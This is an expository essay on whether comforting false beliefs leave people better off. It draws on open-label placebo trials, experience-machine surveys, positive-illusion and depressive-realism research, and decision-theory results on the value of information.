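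An open-label placebo is an inert treatment given to patients who are told it is inert. Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, tested one on 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a long-lasting condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits. They randomly assigned 37 to take placebo pills for three weeks and 43 to take none. Both groups spent the same time with friendly clinicians, and both could keep taking their usual medicines.

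Before the patients knew which group they were in, a doctor or nurse spent about fifteen minutes explaining the pills to them. The clinician said that the pills contained no medication, that the placebo effect is powerful, and that the body can respond to a pill automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell. The clinician also said that a positive attitude would help but was not necessary, but that taking the pills faithfully was critical. The bottle was labeled "placebo pills." When the researchers later asked what had been in the pills, 22 of the 29 patients who answered wrote "nothing" or named something like sugar or flour. One wrote that it was possibly a test medication.

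After three weeks, 59% of the placebo group reported adequate relief in the past week, compared with 35% of the patients not given the placebo, a difference of about one patient in four. On a seven-point scale, where 4 means no change and 5 means slightly improved, the placebo group averaged 5.0 and the other group 3.9. Kaptchuk and colleagues described the trial as a small pilot study that other researchers would need to repeat.

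Other trials have tested open-label placebos, which people know are placebos, in many conditions. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined results for 4,554 people from 60 randomised trials. Open-label placebos improved outcomes by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person on an open-label placebo did better than about 64% of the comparison group. The average improvement was 0.47 standard deviations in patients and 0.29 in people without a diagnosed illness.

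The benefit was mostly in what people reported. The effect was 0.39 on questionnaires and ratings, but 0.09 on objective physiological or behavioural measures, too small to distinguish from zero. Deception may not achieve much more. Fendel and colleagues cite an analysis of deceptive placebos that found an effect of 0.26 on patients' reports and 0.13 on observers' ratings. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes an asthma trial in which concealed placebos relieved patients' symptoms without improving their lung function.

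Two newer trials partly fit this pattern. *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 patients who took open placebos for three months alongside their usual care with 62 who had usual care alone. The pills did not significantly reduce the number of days with a headache, but 47% of the placebo group felt they had improved, compared with 24% of the others, and the placebo group rated themselves as less disabled by pain. *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress* (Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge, 2026), which studied 134 students in the month before an oral exam, did find an effect on an objective measure. Cortisol, a hormone that builds up in hair during long periods of stress, fell in students who took open placebos and rose in the others. The difference was modest,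 and the placebo group did not get significantly better grades overall, so the cortisol result needs repeating.

### Whether concealment adds anything

A defender of deception could accept these results and still say that a hidden placebo would have worked better. Anthony Lembo and colleagues tested this in *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome* (2021) by assigning 262 adults to six weeks of an open placebo, a double-blind placebo or no pill. In the double-blind part of the trial, neither patients nor staff knew who was getting a placebo and who was getting peppermint oil. On a 500-point scale of symptom severity, patients improved by 90.6 points with the open placebo, 100.3 with the double-blind placebo and 52.3 with no pill. The open placebo was significantly better than no pill and not significantly worse than the double-blind placebo.

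This is good evidence that concealment is not necessary, but weaker evidence that it adds nothing. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two placebos, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 18 points in favour of the open placebo to about 37 in favour of the concealed one. The open placebo beat no pill by 38 points, so concealment might add nothing, or it might nearly double the benefit.

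The double-blind patients were uncertain rather than deceived. Ballou and colleagues report that their bottles said "Placebo or Peppermint Oil Capsule". Some patients still ended up with a false belief. When Haas and colleagues interviewed people from the trial, double-blind patients who felt better tended to conclude that they had been taking peppermint oil. But a doctor who calls a sugar pill a strong new drug might get a larger effect than either placebo in the trial.

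Few researchers have compared open placebos with outright deception. In *A randomized controlled trial of effects of open-label placebo*, Schaefer, Zimmermann and Enck (2023) mention a heat-pain experiment by Locher and colleagues in which people given an open placebo rated the pain about as intense and unpleasant as people given a deceptive one did. In their own hay fever trial, patients given an open placebo did better on several measures than those given a double-blind one. However, each group had only 20 to 26 people, and the double-blind placebo worked no better than usual treatment, so there was no ordinary placebo effect to compare with the effect of the open placebo.

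### Politeness, disappointment and the script

People in these trials know whether they are getting the placebo. Those who get it may report improvement to please a friendly doctor, and those who get nothing may feel let down and report less. In the 2010 trial, 9 of the 38 untreated patients who answered said they were at least a little disappointed. Under the standard method for judging the reliability of trials, every open-label study would have counted as having a high risk of bias for this reason. Fendel and colleagues relaxed the rule to tell better trials from worse ones, and even then they rated only two of the 60 as low-risk.

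Some experimenters avoid disappointing participants by giving everyone the same treatment with different explanations. Schaefer, Liedtke and Enge (2025), in *Roles of administration route, expectation, and belief in placebos*, showed distressing pictures to 122 volunteers and gave them all a saltwater nasal spray. They told some that it was a placebo that could reduce distress, and told the others that it would improve some physiological readings. Distress fell further in the group told it was a placebo. Fendel and colleagues analysed seven such comparisons and found an average effect of 0.50, so disappointment probably does not explain the whole benefit. Politeness might still explain some of it, because only the group told about the placebo knew what the experimenters hoped to hear. Politeness is less of a problem when open placebos are compared with concealed ones, since both groups have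 a pill that might help them.

Another objection is that the patients were still told a comforting story, that placebos are powerful. Kaptchuk and colleagues themselves cite a review of 202 trials that found little evidence of worthwhile benefits from placebos in general, although the effect was larger in the 28 trials designed to study placebo effects. According to the script that Ballou and colleagues published, clinicians in Lembo's trial told patients that people on placebos often improve nearly as much as people on active medication. That is true, but many of those people would have improved anyway, and a patient who does not know this may give the pill too much credit. If the relief depended on such exaggeration, open-label placebos would still rely on a falsehood, though a smaller one.

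The evidence is mixed on whether the benefit of an open placebo depends on the patient expecting it to work. Trials that gave an encouraging explanation had an average effect of 0.38, and those that gave a plain one had an effect of 0.11. But only eight comparisons used a plain explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the nasal spray experiment, people who believed more strongly in open placebos had a somewhat larger fall in distress, but the experimenters asked about this belief only afterwards, when feeling better could already have strengthened it. Liedtke and colleagues asked their students beforehand and found no link between belief or expectation and benefit. *A systematic review and meta analysis of open label placebo effects* (Borg, Gedin and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible mechanisms, including conditioning, in which the body responds to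 the routine of taking a pill whatever the patient thinks of it.

Even if the benefit comes from the patient's expectation, the expectation need not be false. If she feels somewhat better because she expected to, her expectation was true, like that of James's man who makes friends because he assumes that people will like him. A doctor can now truthfully tell her that people who take these pills often report modest relief and that nobody is sure why. Researchers have yet to show that telling patients this works as well as the more enthusiastic script of 2010.

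### Consolation about death and loss

A patient with irritable bowel syndrome can get pain relief from a pill whatever she thinks is in it. Consolation is often different, because it comes from thinking that something is true. A widow may be comforted by the expectation of seeing her husband again. If she stops believing that she will, she can no longer look forward to it, though she may still find the funeral service beautiful. The father in Williams's example wants a hypnotist to make him believe that his drowned son is alive. Acting as if the son were alive would probably be worse for him than doing nothing, because if he laid a place for the boy at dinner, he would have to look at the empty chair.

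This is the most serious difficulty for the fourth position, although it does not apply to every kind of consolation. A religious funeral also gives the widow company, familiar words and something to do, and she can have all of these without believing in an afterlife. She can also hope for a reunion that she thinks unlikely. But if she is certain that death is the end, she cannot even hope for one. Acceptance and honest substitutes may then give her some comfort, but not the comfort of expecting to see her husband again.

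Enthusiasm may also depend partly on belief. Haas and colleagues found that double-blind patients often described themselves as thrilled or grateful, while open-label patients were more ambivalent and less likely to credit the pill when they improved. The two groups had similar symptom relief, but a person who wanted to feel excited about the treatment would have done better not knowing whether the pill was a placebo.

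### What would settle the matter for a given benefit

To find out whether a benefit needs a false belief, researchers would compare people who have the belief with people who get an honest alternative and people who get neither, giving all of them the same care and attention. The share of the benefit that the honest alternative supplies is

(honest − neither) / (false belief − neither)

In Lembo's trial, with the double-blind placebo standing in for the false belief, the share of the benefit obtained without that belief is 38.3 / 48.0, or about 80%. Researchers would have to decide in advance how large a shortfall would justify a lie, and then run a trial big enough to detect it. Suppose they chose 20 points on the 500-point symptom scale. If scores varied about as much as in Lembo's trial, and the two treatments were equally good, they would need about 330 people in each group to have an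 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall that large, and Lembo's trial had fewer than 90 in each.

If such a trial ruled out the shortfall, that benefit could not justify the deception. If deceived patients did better by more than 20 points, the benefit would depend partly on the false belief, and one would still have to ask what harm the belief did them.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe in an afterlife, but they could follow members of a congregation for many years and compare those who keep both the faith and the practice, those who keep only the practice, and those who give up both. If the people who only practise coped with a bereavement as well as the believers did, belief would seem to add little. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who can lose their faith and keep practising may never have relied on it much for comfort.

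Smith's case would be easier to study. Doctors can give different kinds of support to patients who know their prognosis, then compare how well they sleep with how well patients who expect a cure sleep. In the meantime, Jones can ask Smith what he is afraid of. If he fears pain, or worries about who will look after his children, she may be able to help him sleep without leaving him to believe in a cure.

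## Whether comfortable illusions leave people better off

Smith's false belief adds little to his comfort if Jones finds an honest way to help him sleep. Otherwise, he sleeps well only because he is mistaken, and many people would say he is better off that way. Whether they are right depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers dispute, and partly on how illusions affect people over the years, which psychologists have tried to measure.

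### What counts as being better off

On one view, only a person's experiences can make him better or worse off, so a mistake that Smith never discovers does him no harm in itself. The best-known version is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. On a rival view, a person is better off to the extent that he gets what he wants. If Smith wants to know how ill he is, his false belief deprives him of something he wants, even if he sleeps well. Most of the cancer outpatients mentioned earlier wanted to know. If Smith wants only peace of mind, the two views agree about his case.

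In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick devised a famous test of the view that only experiences affect how well off we are. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his later version, in which you enter for life and forget that you have done so. Other people can have machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If the view is right, you should enter unless your real life is likely to be just as pleasant. Most people say they would refuse, and many philosophers concluded that contact with reality must be good for us in itself.

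But people may refuse for other reasons. About a third of the refusals in one survey came from people who had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that philosophers could test for this preference by asking whether you would leave a machine you were already in.

Whether people prefer reality to Nozick's experience machine depends on how the case is described. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students who read Nozick's case preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard told other students that they had been living in a machine all along. When their real life was in a maximum security prison, 3 of 24 chose to leave the machine. When they would have woken up as a millionaire in Monaco, half chose to leave.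 Weijers then tried to remove the preference for the familiar by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. About 55% said that Boris should choose the machine.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that someone can value reality and still think that Boris would give up too much pleasure by choosing it. Rowland therefore made Boris's real and illusory lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said that he should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises this survey for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose. A better objection is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality, so someone who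 is nearly certain that only experiences matter might still choose it in case she is wrong.

Together, the surveys suggest that most people give some weight to reality but will trade it for enough pleasure. They give less guidance on how much weight it deserves. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) mentions people who would refuse the machine themselves but advise a stranger to enter it permanently. The machine is also far more extreme than Smith's illusion, because he is wrong about one fact and right about nearly everything else, including who loves him. Such differences affect people's answers. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that improves people's feelings without changing what they perceive, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%.

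Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman is closer to Smith's case. The businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. Most readers think he had a worse life than a man with the same experiences who really was loved. Some of that reaction may be disapproval of the deceivers, but probably not all of it, since most people want their families to love them and would not be satisfied with only believing it.

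### The case for positive illusions

Psychologists have mostly measured how satisfied, cheerful or depressed people are. Their results are therefore directly relevant to the view that only experiences determine how well off a person is. If other things matter too, an illusion could improve all these scores and still leave a person worse off.

In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) challenged the common view at the time that a healthy mind sees itself accurately. They argued that most people have positive illusions about themselves and their prospects, and that these illusions help them be happy, care about others and work productively, perhaps most of all after a failure or a threat.

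Much of Taylor and Brown's evidence that people have such illusions came from surveys in which most people rated themselves above average, including as drivers. Most people can be better than average if a few are very bad, although Taylor and Brown call this logically impossible. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, nine have fewer than the average of one. A more serious problem is that such a survey cannot show which people are wrong. A woman who says she drives better than most may be right, and if she is also happy, her happiness is no evidence that illusions help. Taylor and Brown also cited more direct evidence, including a study in which students worked on a task in groups and then rated their own friendliness and assertiveness more highly than observers did.

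McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, asked whether natural selection could have favoured any false beliefs. To qualify, a false belief had to be regularly useful in itself, not just a side effect of something useful. Some car mirrors, for example, make objects look further away than they are, but drivers benefit from the wider view, not from the distortion. The error also had to be a real belief rather than just a cautious way of acting. Someone who avoids every unfamiliar mushroom need not believe that they are all poisonous. McKay and Dennett concluded that, of the candidates they had considered, only positive illusions met these conditions.

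Even if they are right, it does not follow that positive illusions make people happier. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, including fear. Their conclusion also depends on psychologists' evidence that the illusions are useful, which researchers have disputed since Taylor and Brown's paper.

### What believers report and what others see

*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined studies of 299 samples, with 126,916 people in all, on self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in an unrealistically positive light. Self-enhancement had a correlation of 0.18 with self-reported well-being, as measured by life satisfaction, mood and depression. In the studies that compared self-ratings with an outside benchmark, such as an intelligence test, the correlation was 0.20. These correlations are small. If both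 self-enhancement and well-being follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 means that someone in the more self-enhancing half of the population has about a 56% chance of also being in the happier half. The correlation was similar, at 0.16, among people facing illness, unemployment or other hardship.

Self-enhancers did less well in their relationships. Strangers liked them slightly more than they liked other people, but people who already knew them did not. Those who overrated their competence or dominance tended to strike others as more assertive and colder.

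Schimmack, a psychologist who writes at Replication Index, argues that most of this research is flawed because the same people rated both themselves and their happiness. A woman who answers every question about herself a little too favourably will overstate both her intelligence and her happiness. A researcher who studies many people like her will find a correlation between illusions and happiness even if the illusions have benefited no one.

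Dufner and colleagues had looked for this problem by examining 29 studies in which other people judged how happy or well adjusted someone was. The correlation fell to 0.12, which lowers the chance of being in the happier half to about 54%. Schimmack doubts even this figure because many of the studies measured self-enhancement with questionnaires that also pick up real differences in personality, and some relied on first impressions. In one group of 124 people, the correlation between self-enhancement and others' ratings of a person's adjustment fell from 0.36 at the start to −0.11 later. In a study of 458 students and both their parents, Schimmack and Hyunji Kim found no significant link between positive illusions and the part of the students' well-being on which all three family members agreed. Schimmack says this does not prove that there is no benefit.

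Mental health experts made the judgments in six studies of 681 people, and the correlation was 0.25. This is the best evidence against Schimmack's explanation, but it is not conclusive. Experts usually learn how people are doing by asking them, and someone who exaggerates on a questionnaire may also exaggerate in an interview.

Other methods create the opposite bias. Suppose Tom's roommate dislikes him and rates him as incompetent and miserable. A researcher who subtracts the roommate's rating of Tom's competence from Tom's own will find a large gap and count Tom as a self-enhancer. Tom will then look like an unhappy self-enhancer, but both results come from the roommate's dislike of him. Dufner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17 in the three studies that used this method, and they excluded those studies from the figure of 0.12.

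They also combined ten studies that followed 1,432 people over time. People who self-enhanced more tended to be better adjusted later, after allowing for how well adjusted they were at the start, with a standardised effect of 0.14. This makes it more plausible that self-enhancement contributes to well-being, but does not rule out other causes, such as a good job that raises both. Some studies have also found that happier people later self-enhance more, so each may influence the other.

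### A favourable self-view and an inflated one

A person can think highly of herself and be right. Suppose four people take a reasoning test marked out of 10 and rate their own ability, and their happiness depends only on how highly they rate themselves.

| Person | Test score | Self-rating | Overestimate | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Clara | 9 | 5 | −4 | 5 |
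| David | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Across these four people, the correlation between overestimating oneself and being happy is 0.71. But Ben, whose self-view is inflated, is no happier than Anna, whose self-view is just as favourable and also accurate, so the correlation does not show that inflated self-views make people happy.

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, propose a way to tell the two apart. Let *S* be a person's self-rating, *T* the test score and *H* happiness, and fit the equation

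*H* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*T*

Inflation predicts happiness only if *b*₁ is positive and *b*₂ is negative. The first condition means that, of two people with the same ability, the one with the higher self-view is happier. The second means that, of two people with the same self-view, the less able one is happier. In the table *b*₁ is 1 and *b*₂ is 0, so the second condition fails.

According to Humberg and colleagues, many earlier studies mistook the effects of a favourable self-view for those of an inflated one. This can happen even when researchers adjust self-ratings for ability instead of subtracting one from the other, so it is also unclear how to interpret the benchmark correlation of 0.20 in the work of Dufner and colleagues. Dufner is an author of both papers. Klaus Fiedler objected in 2021 that the newer method, condition-based regression analysis, can give wrong results with some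 patterns of data. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues deny this in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis*.

Humberg, Geukes, Hutteman and colleagues (2019), in *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?*, tested six competing hypotheses using five studies of 2,823 people. They compared people's views of their own reasoning and vocabulary with their test results. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was simply how favourably people saw themselves. Inflation mattered in some specific cases, but the evidence was generally against both the idea that accuracy is best and the popular compromise that a little inflation is best.

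This weakens Taylor and Brown's case, since it suggests that being wrong about oneself usually brings no benefit of its own. But it does not show that Ben would be better off without his illusion. If thinking highly of himself makes him happy, he gains from his mistake, because someone who scores 5 cannot accurately rate himself 9. His false opinion then comforts him as much as the truth comforts Anna. He might get the same comfort without the false belief by improving his reasoning, or by taking pride in something he does well. And if people think well of themselves because they are already happy, correcting Ben's self-rating might not make him less happy.

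### Expectations that come due

Few adults ever have their vocabulary tested, so they can overrate it for decades, but they soon find out whether their expectations about money were right. De Meza and Dawson (2020) used a British survey in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* that asked people every year whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially a year later. The next year it asked them what had happened. De Meza and Dawson followed 1,601 people who took part in all 18 rounds, and averaged each person's answers over the whole period to separate lasting optimism from bad luck in a single year.

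Life satisfaction was 13.5% lower for the most optimistic people than for realists, and 21.8% lower for the most pessimistic. Psychological distress was 11.8% higher for the optimists and 37.2% higher for the pessimists. These figures come from a fitted curve and describe extreme cases. The optimist expects her finances to improve every year, although on balance they stay the same.

The results for milder optimism look much less worrying. De Meza and Dawson also fitted a simpler curve to each person's average forecasting error, *e*, which is positive for optimists. For a given financial record, its predicted effect on life satisfaction, measured on a seven-point scale, is

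0.09*e* − 0.54*e*²

If a person's finances never changed, but in one year out of four she expected to be better off, her *e* would be 0.25. The formula gives her a loss of about 0.01 points, too small to notice. If she made the same mistake every year, her *e* would be 1 and she would lose 0.45 points. The curve peaks at an *e* of 0.08, which is too close to zero to distinguish slight optimism from realism using the survey.

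Disappointment may explain part of the loss. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* reports that people who turned out less satisfied with life than they had expected tended to have lower well-being afterwards, whereas those who did better than expected showed no gain. This suggests that pessimists don't benefit from pleasant surprises. In another study, students predicted their exam results just before learning them, and optimism on balance made them feel worse. But the study measured their feelings too late to capture any pleasure from weeks of looking forward to a good mark.

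The survey does not show that wrong expectations caused the lower well-being, because something else may make people both unhappy and bad at forecasting. De Meza and Dawson did find the same pattern after allowing for income, education and personality, and they found no sign that people forecast better when they became happier. But they compared people with similar financial results, which leaves out any benefit that optimists get from working harder and earning more. If there is such a benefit, the study shows only that pessimism is worse than realism. However, de Meza and Dawson cite experiments in which raising people's optimism did not significantly improve their performance. The survey also measured only expectations about money, but the optimists were more likely to smoke, which suggests that they may have been overconfident about their health too.

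These results seem to conflict with those of Humberg and colleagues, who found little evidence that accuracy was best. The results may differ because events contradict a financial forecast far more often than they contradict a person's opinion of her vocabulary. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer studied self-views that events do test, such as students' opinions of their academic ability. According to Taylor and colleagues' (2003) summary of that work, people who overrated themselves felt better at first, but as evidence against their self-views mounted, their self-esteem fell and they put less effort into their tasks. This may still be compatible with the positive long-term effect that Dufner and colleagues found, because they counted life satisfaction, mood and depression as adjustment, and a student whose self-esteem falls may still be fairly content.

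Smith's belief is more like a financial forecast than an opinion about vocabulary, because each scan may contradict it. He may spend his last months more shocked than if he had known from the start, or he may die before he realises he was wrong. None of these studies followed people with beliefs like his, so they offer only a rough guide to what he stands to gain or lose.

### Whether depressed people see more clearly

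Taylor and Brown also cited evidence about people who seemed to lack the illusions. Several studies had found that mildly depressed people judged themselves and their control over events more accurately than other people did, a pattern psychologists call depressive realism. If the pattern is real, more accurate judgment may go with low mood.

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson ran the best-known experiment. As *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes it, students decided in each round whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. The button had no effect on the light. Mildly depressed students were better at recognising this, while the others thought they had some control.

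Later results have been mixed. *Illusions of causality* says that researchers have repeated the finding under many conditions. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, less depressed volunteers rated their control at 14.9 on average and more depressed volunteers at 1.2, when the correct rating was zero. The difference was barely statistically significant. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) announced their analysis plan in advance and tested 246 online workers and 134 students with improved measures. They found no link between depressive symptoms and either overconfidence or an illusion of control.

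Even when the effect appears, *Illusions of causality* suggests that depressed people may just be more passive, rather than seeing more clearly. Suppose the light comes on in three rounds out of four, whether or not anyone presses the button. Someone who presses it in 36 of 40 rounds will see the light follow a press about 27 times, and has only four chances to learn that it also comes on without one. A person who presses half the time gets a fairer sample, but that is little evidence of whether she is deceiving herself.

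*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* raises the possibility that the other students were right. Rachel Msetfi and colleagues found the original effect only when the light came on often and there were long gaps between rounds. During a gap nobody can press the button, and the light stays off. Suppose the light comes on in 15 of 20 rounds with a press and 15 of 20 without. The difference is

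15/20 − 15/20 = 0

so pressing makes no difference. But if a student counts 20 gaps as further occasions without a press, the difference becomes

15/20 − 15/40 = 0.375

and pressing does seem to help. On this reading, the depressed students got the experimenters' answer by ignoring what happened in the gaps.

Depressive realism therefore gives Taylor and Brown little support. Even if depressed people did see things more accurately, that would not show that illusions protect against depression, because depression might itself cause people to lose their illusions.

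### An experiment on cause and effect

To find out whether illusions make people better off, researchers would need to assign beliefs at random and follow the people who hold them. Experimenters have done this with shorter-lived expectations. *A randomized trial investigating the impact of response expectancy* tested an exercise in which people count their blessings. Pessimists led to expect a benefit felt more positive immediately afterwards than pessimists told nothing about what to expect. Pessimists given a mix of ambiguous and negative expectations also did, so hopefulness alone cannot explain the result.

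A better experiment would produce all four kinds of people in the table above. Researchers would give a randomly chosen half of their volunteers training that improved their reasoning. They would then tell half of the trained group and half of the untrained group that they had scored high, and tell the rest that they had scored low. Trained volunteers who were told they had scored high would think well of themselves correctly, like Anna, and untrained volunteers who were told the same would do so mistakenly, like Ben. Those told they had scored low would resemble Clara and David. After a year or more, the volunteers would rate their own well-being, and relatives who did not know what the volunteers had been told would rate it too.

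If people told that they had done well were happier whether or not it was true, a favourable self-view would itself be making them happier. If those told this falsely were happier than people who knew they had done badly, but less happy than people who really had done well, the illusion would help, though less than a real improvement. If they were no happier than people who knew they had done badly, the correlations in earlier studies would probably have some other cause.

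The experiment would have to be very large. Suppose that raising someone's self-view by one standard deviation raises relatives' ratings by 0.12 standard deviations, and that a high score raises the average self-view by half a standard deviation. The expected difference in relatives' ratings is then only 0.06 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 4,400 people told that they did well and another 4,400 told that they did badly. They would be deceiving half of all these people for a year, including able people like Clara who were told that they did badly. Leaving out Clara's group would be more humane, but the researchers could then no longer tell how much of Anna's happiness came from her ability and how much from knowing about it.

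## What a false belief costs beyond the comfort it gives

People act on their beliefs, so an illusion that makes someone happier may also lead her into bad decisions. Two mathematical results seem to disagree about how these effects balance. According to one, a rational person never does better by turning down free information, but according to the other, she nearly always does better with at least a slight illusion.

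### Why free information should do no harm

The statistician I. J. Good published the first result in 1967, in reply to A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use all his evidence. The horse's probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it differs from its probability given everything the bettor knows, but each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that more evidence leads to better choices on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains Good's proof and shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931.

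Suppose a woman has a 0.2 chance of having a tumour that an operation would cure. The operation is unpleasant, so having it is worth 70 units to her whether or not she has the tumour. Going without is worth 100 if she has no tumour and 0 if she has one. If she decides now, going without has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is better than 70. A free and perfectly reliable scan would let her have the operation only if she needed it, which is worth

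0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94

so the scan gains her 14 units. A scan that was right nine times in ten would still raise her expected utility to 90.2. If it was right only six times in ten, even a bad result would raise the chance of a tumour to just 27%, and she would go without the operation either way. Her expected utility would stay at 80, so the scan would be useless but harmless.

The same holds for any number of actions and results. For an action *a* and a result *e*, let *v*(*a*, *e*) be the expected utility of the action given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. Then

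Σₑ maxₐ *v*(*a*, *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *v*(*a*, *e*)

The left side is what she can expect if she looks first and picks the best action for each result. The right side is what she can expect if she picks one action for every result. With the perfect scan, operating contributes 56 if the scan is clear and 14 if it shows a tumour, while not operating contributes 80 and 0. Picking the better action for each result gives 80 + 14 = 94, and picking one action for both gives at most 80. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever she learns.

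Good assumed that the woman would revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best action, which a patient who panics at a false alarm does not do. He also assumed that knowing the result would not change the value of the outcomes. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who sensibly refuses to learn who the villain is first, because that would spoil the suspense. One could call reading a spoiled novel a different action from reading an unspoiled one, but then the information takes away an option, and Good's proof doesn't cover that. Dread can change the value of outcomes in much the same way. If learning of a tumour would cause the woman *x* units of dread, the perfect scan is worth 94 − 0.2*x*, and she does better without it once *x* is more than 70.

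Many people turn down information of this kind. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited disorder that reduces healthy life expectancy to about 50. A cheap genetic test predicts the disease perfectly, but Oster and colleagues report that less than 10% of people at risk take it before they have symptoms. Those who had not taken it were too optimistic about their chances and made decisions about children, saving and work as if they did not have the disease. People who knew they had it made quite different decisions. The test would therefore have changed what some of the untested people did, so if only outcomes matter, they gave something up by refusing it.

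### When looking forward is a pleasure

Oster and colleagues explain this behaviour with an economic model from *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005). In the model, people enjoy a good future in advance, so an investor who overestimates her returns is happier while she waits for them. But she also acts on the belief, so she cannot enjoy expecting to be rich while saving as carefully as if she expected to be poor. Brunnermeier and Parker define the best beliefs as those that make a person's life go best on average, counting both the anticipation and what happens.

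They find that a small bias costs very little compared with the pleasure it brings. Someone who saves slightly less than the ideal amount is hardly worse off, because near the best choice small changes make little difference. The cost grows faster than the bias, so an error ten times as large may do a hundred times as much harm. In a simplified version, a bias of size *b* gives comfort worth *kb* and costs *b*² in bad decisions, for a net gain of

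*kb* − *b*²

The gain stops rising when *k* − 2*b* = 0, so the best bias is *k*/2 and the largest possible gain is *k*²/4. If *k* is 2, the best bias is 1, which brings 2 units of comfort and a loss of 1, for a net gain of 1. A bias of 2 gains nothing, and a bias of 3 leaves the person 3 units worse off. But if the belief brings any comfort, a small enough bias leaves the person better off.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's full model, investors take too much risk and like gambles that resemble lottery tickets. Workers overestimate their future income and spend too much while young. On average, they earn less each year than they expected, and they attribute the shortfall to bad luck. Their beliefs become more accurate when mistakes would do more harm. For example, a worker whose income is very risky may view her prospects more realistically if someone offers her insurance. This makes her less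 happy at first, but it leads her to buy the insurance.

Good's result and this one are compatible. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the best beliefs depart from accuracy only because anticipation counts as well as final outcomes. For the same reason, people in the model can be better off without some information. They would not refuse it to protect their beliefs, however, because they think those beliefs are accurate.

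### Where a little optimism does not pay

A small error can still do a lot of harm. Suppose a walker is an hour from the last ferry and plans to set off exactly an hour before it sails. If she thinks the walk is even slightly shorter than it is, she will leave late and miss the ferry. If she loses 10 units by missing it, on top of *b*², the most she can get from an illusion with *k* = 2 is 1 − 10 = −9, so she does best without one. A sensible walker would allow extra time, which would make up for a small illusion, but under the illusion she may also think she doesn't need extra time. Illness can be like this when treatment works only if it starts early. In *Making the future too bright* (2024), the economist Jan Engelmann worries about people who avoid medical help because they think everything will be fine.

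The formula also leaves out what the believer's mistakes cost other people. If they lose three times as much as she does, a bias of 1 still gains her 1 unit but costs them 3. Counting everyone, the total is

2*b* − 4*b*²

which is greatest when *b* is 0.25, a quarter of the bias that suits her best. Clifford's shipowner had even less reason to restrain himself, since the emigrants bore most of the risk and he had insured the ship. Some illusions may even help the believer because they harm others. Lane (2010), in *The Ethics of False Belief*, reports the biologist Robert Trivers's suggestion that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. A politician who has convinced himself that he feels his voters' pain will show none of the usual signs of lying.

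Finally, the believer must not know about the bias. If the worker knew she was overestimating her income by a tenth, she would correct her estimate and lose the comfort. Brunnermeier and Parker assume the mind does the balancing unconsciously. So a bias of *k*/2 might be good for her, but she could not knowingly adopt it.

Like the woman with heart disease, she would need accurate estimates to choose well. If the harm from her mistakes were 4*b*² when she thought it was *b*², a bias of 1 would leave her 2 units worse off instead of 1 unit better off. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people begin with an optimistic view and think harder when the stakes are high, which would spare them the calculation. But people first have to notice that the stakes are high, and a man who is sure his cough is harmless will not think hard about it.

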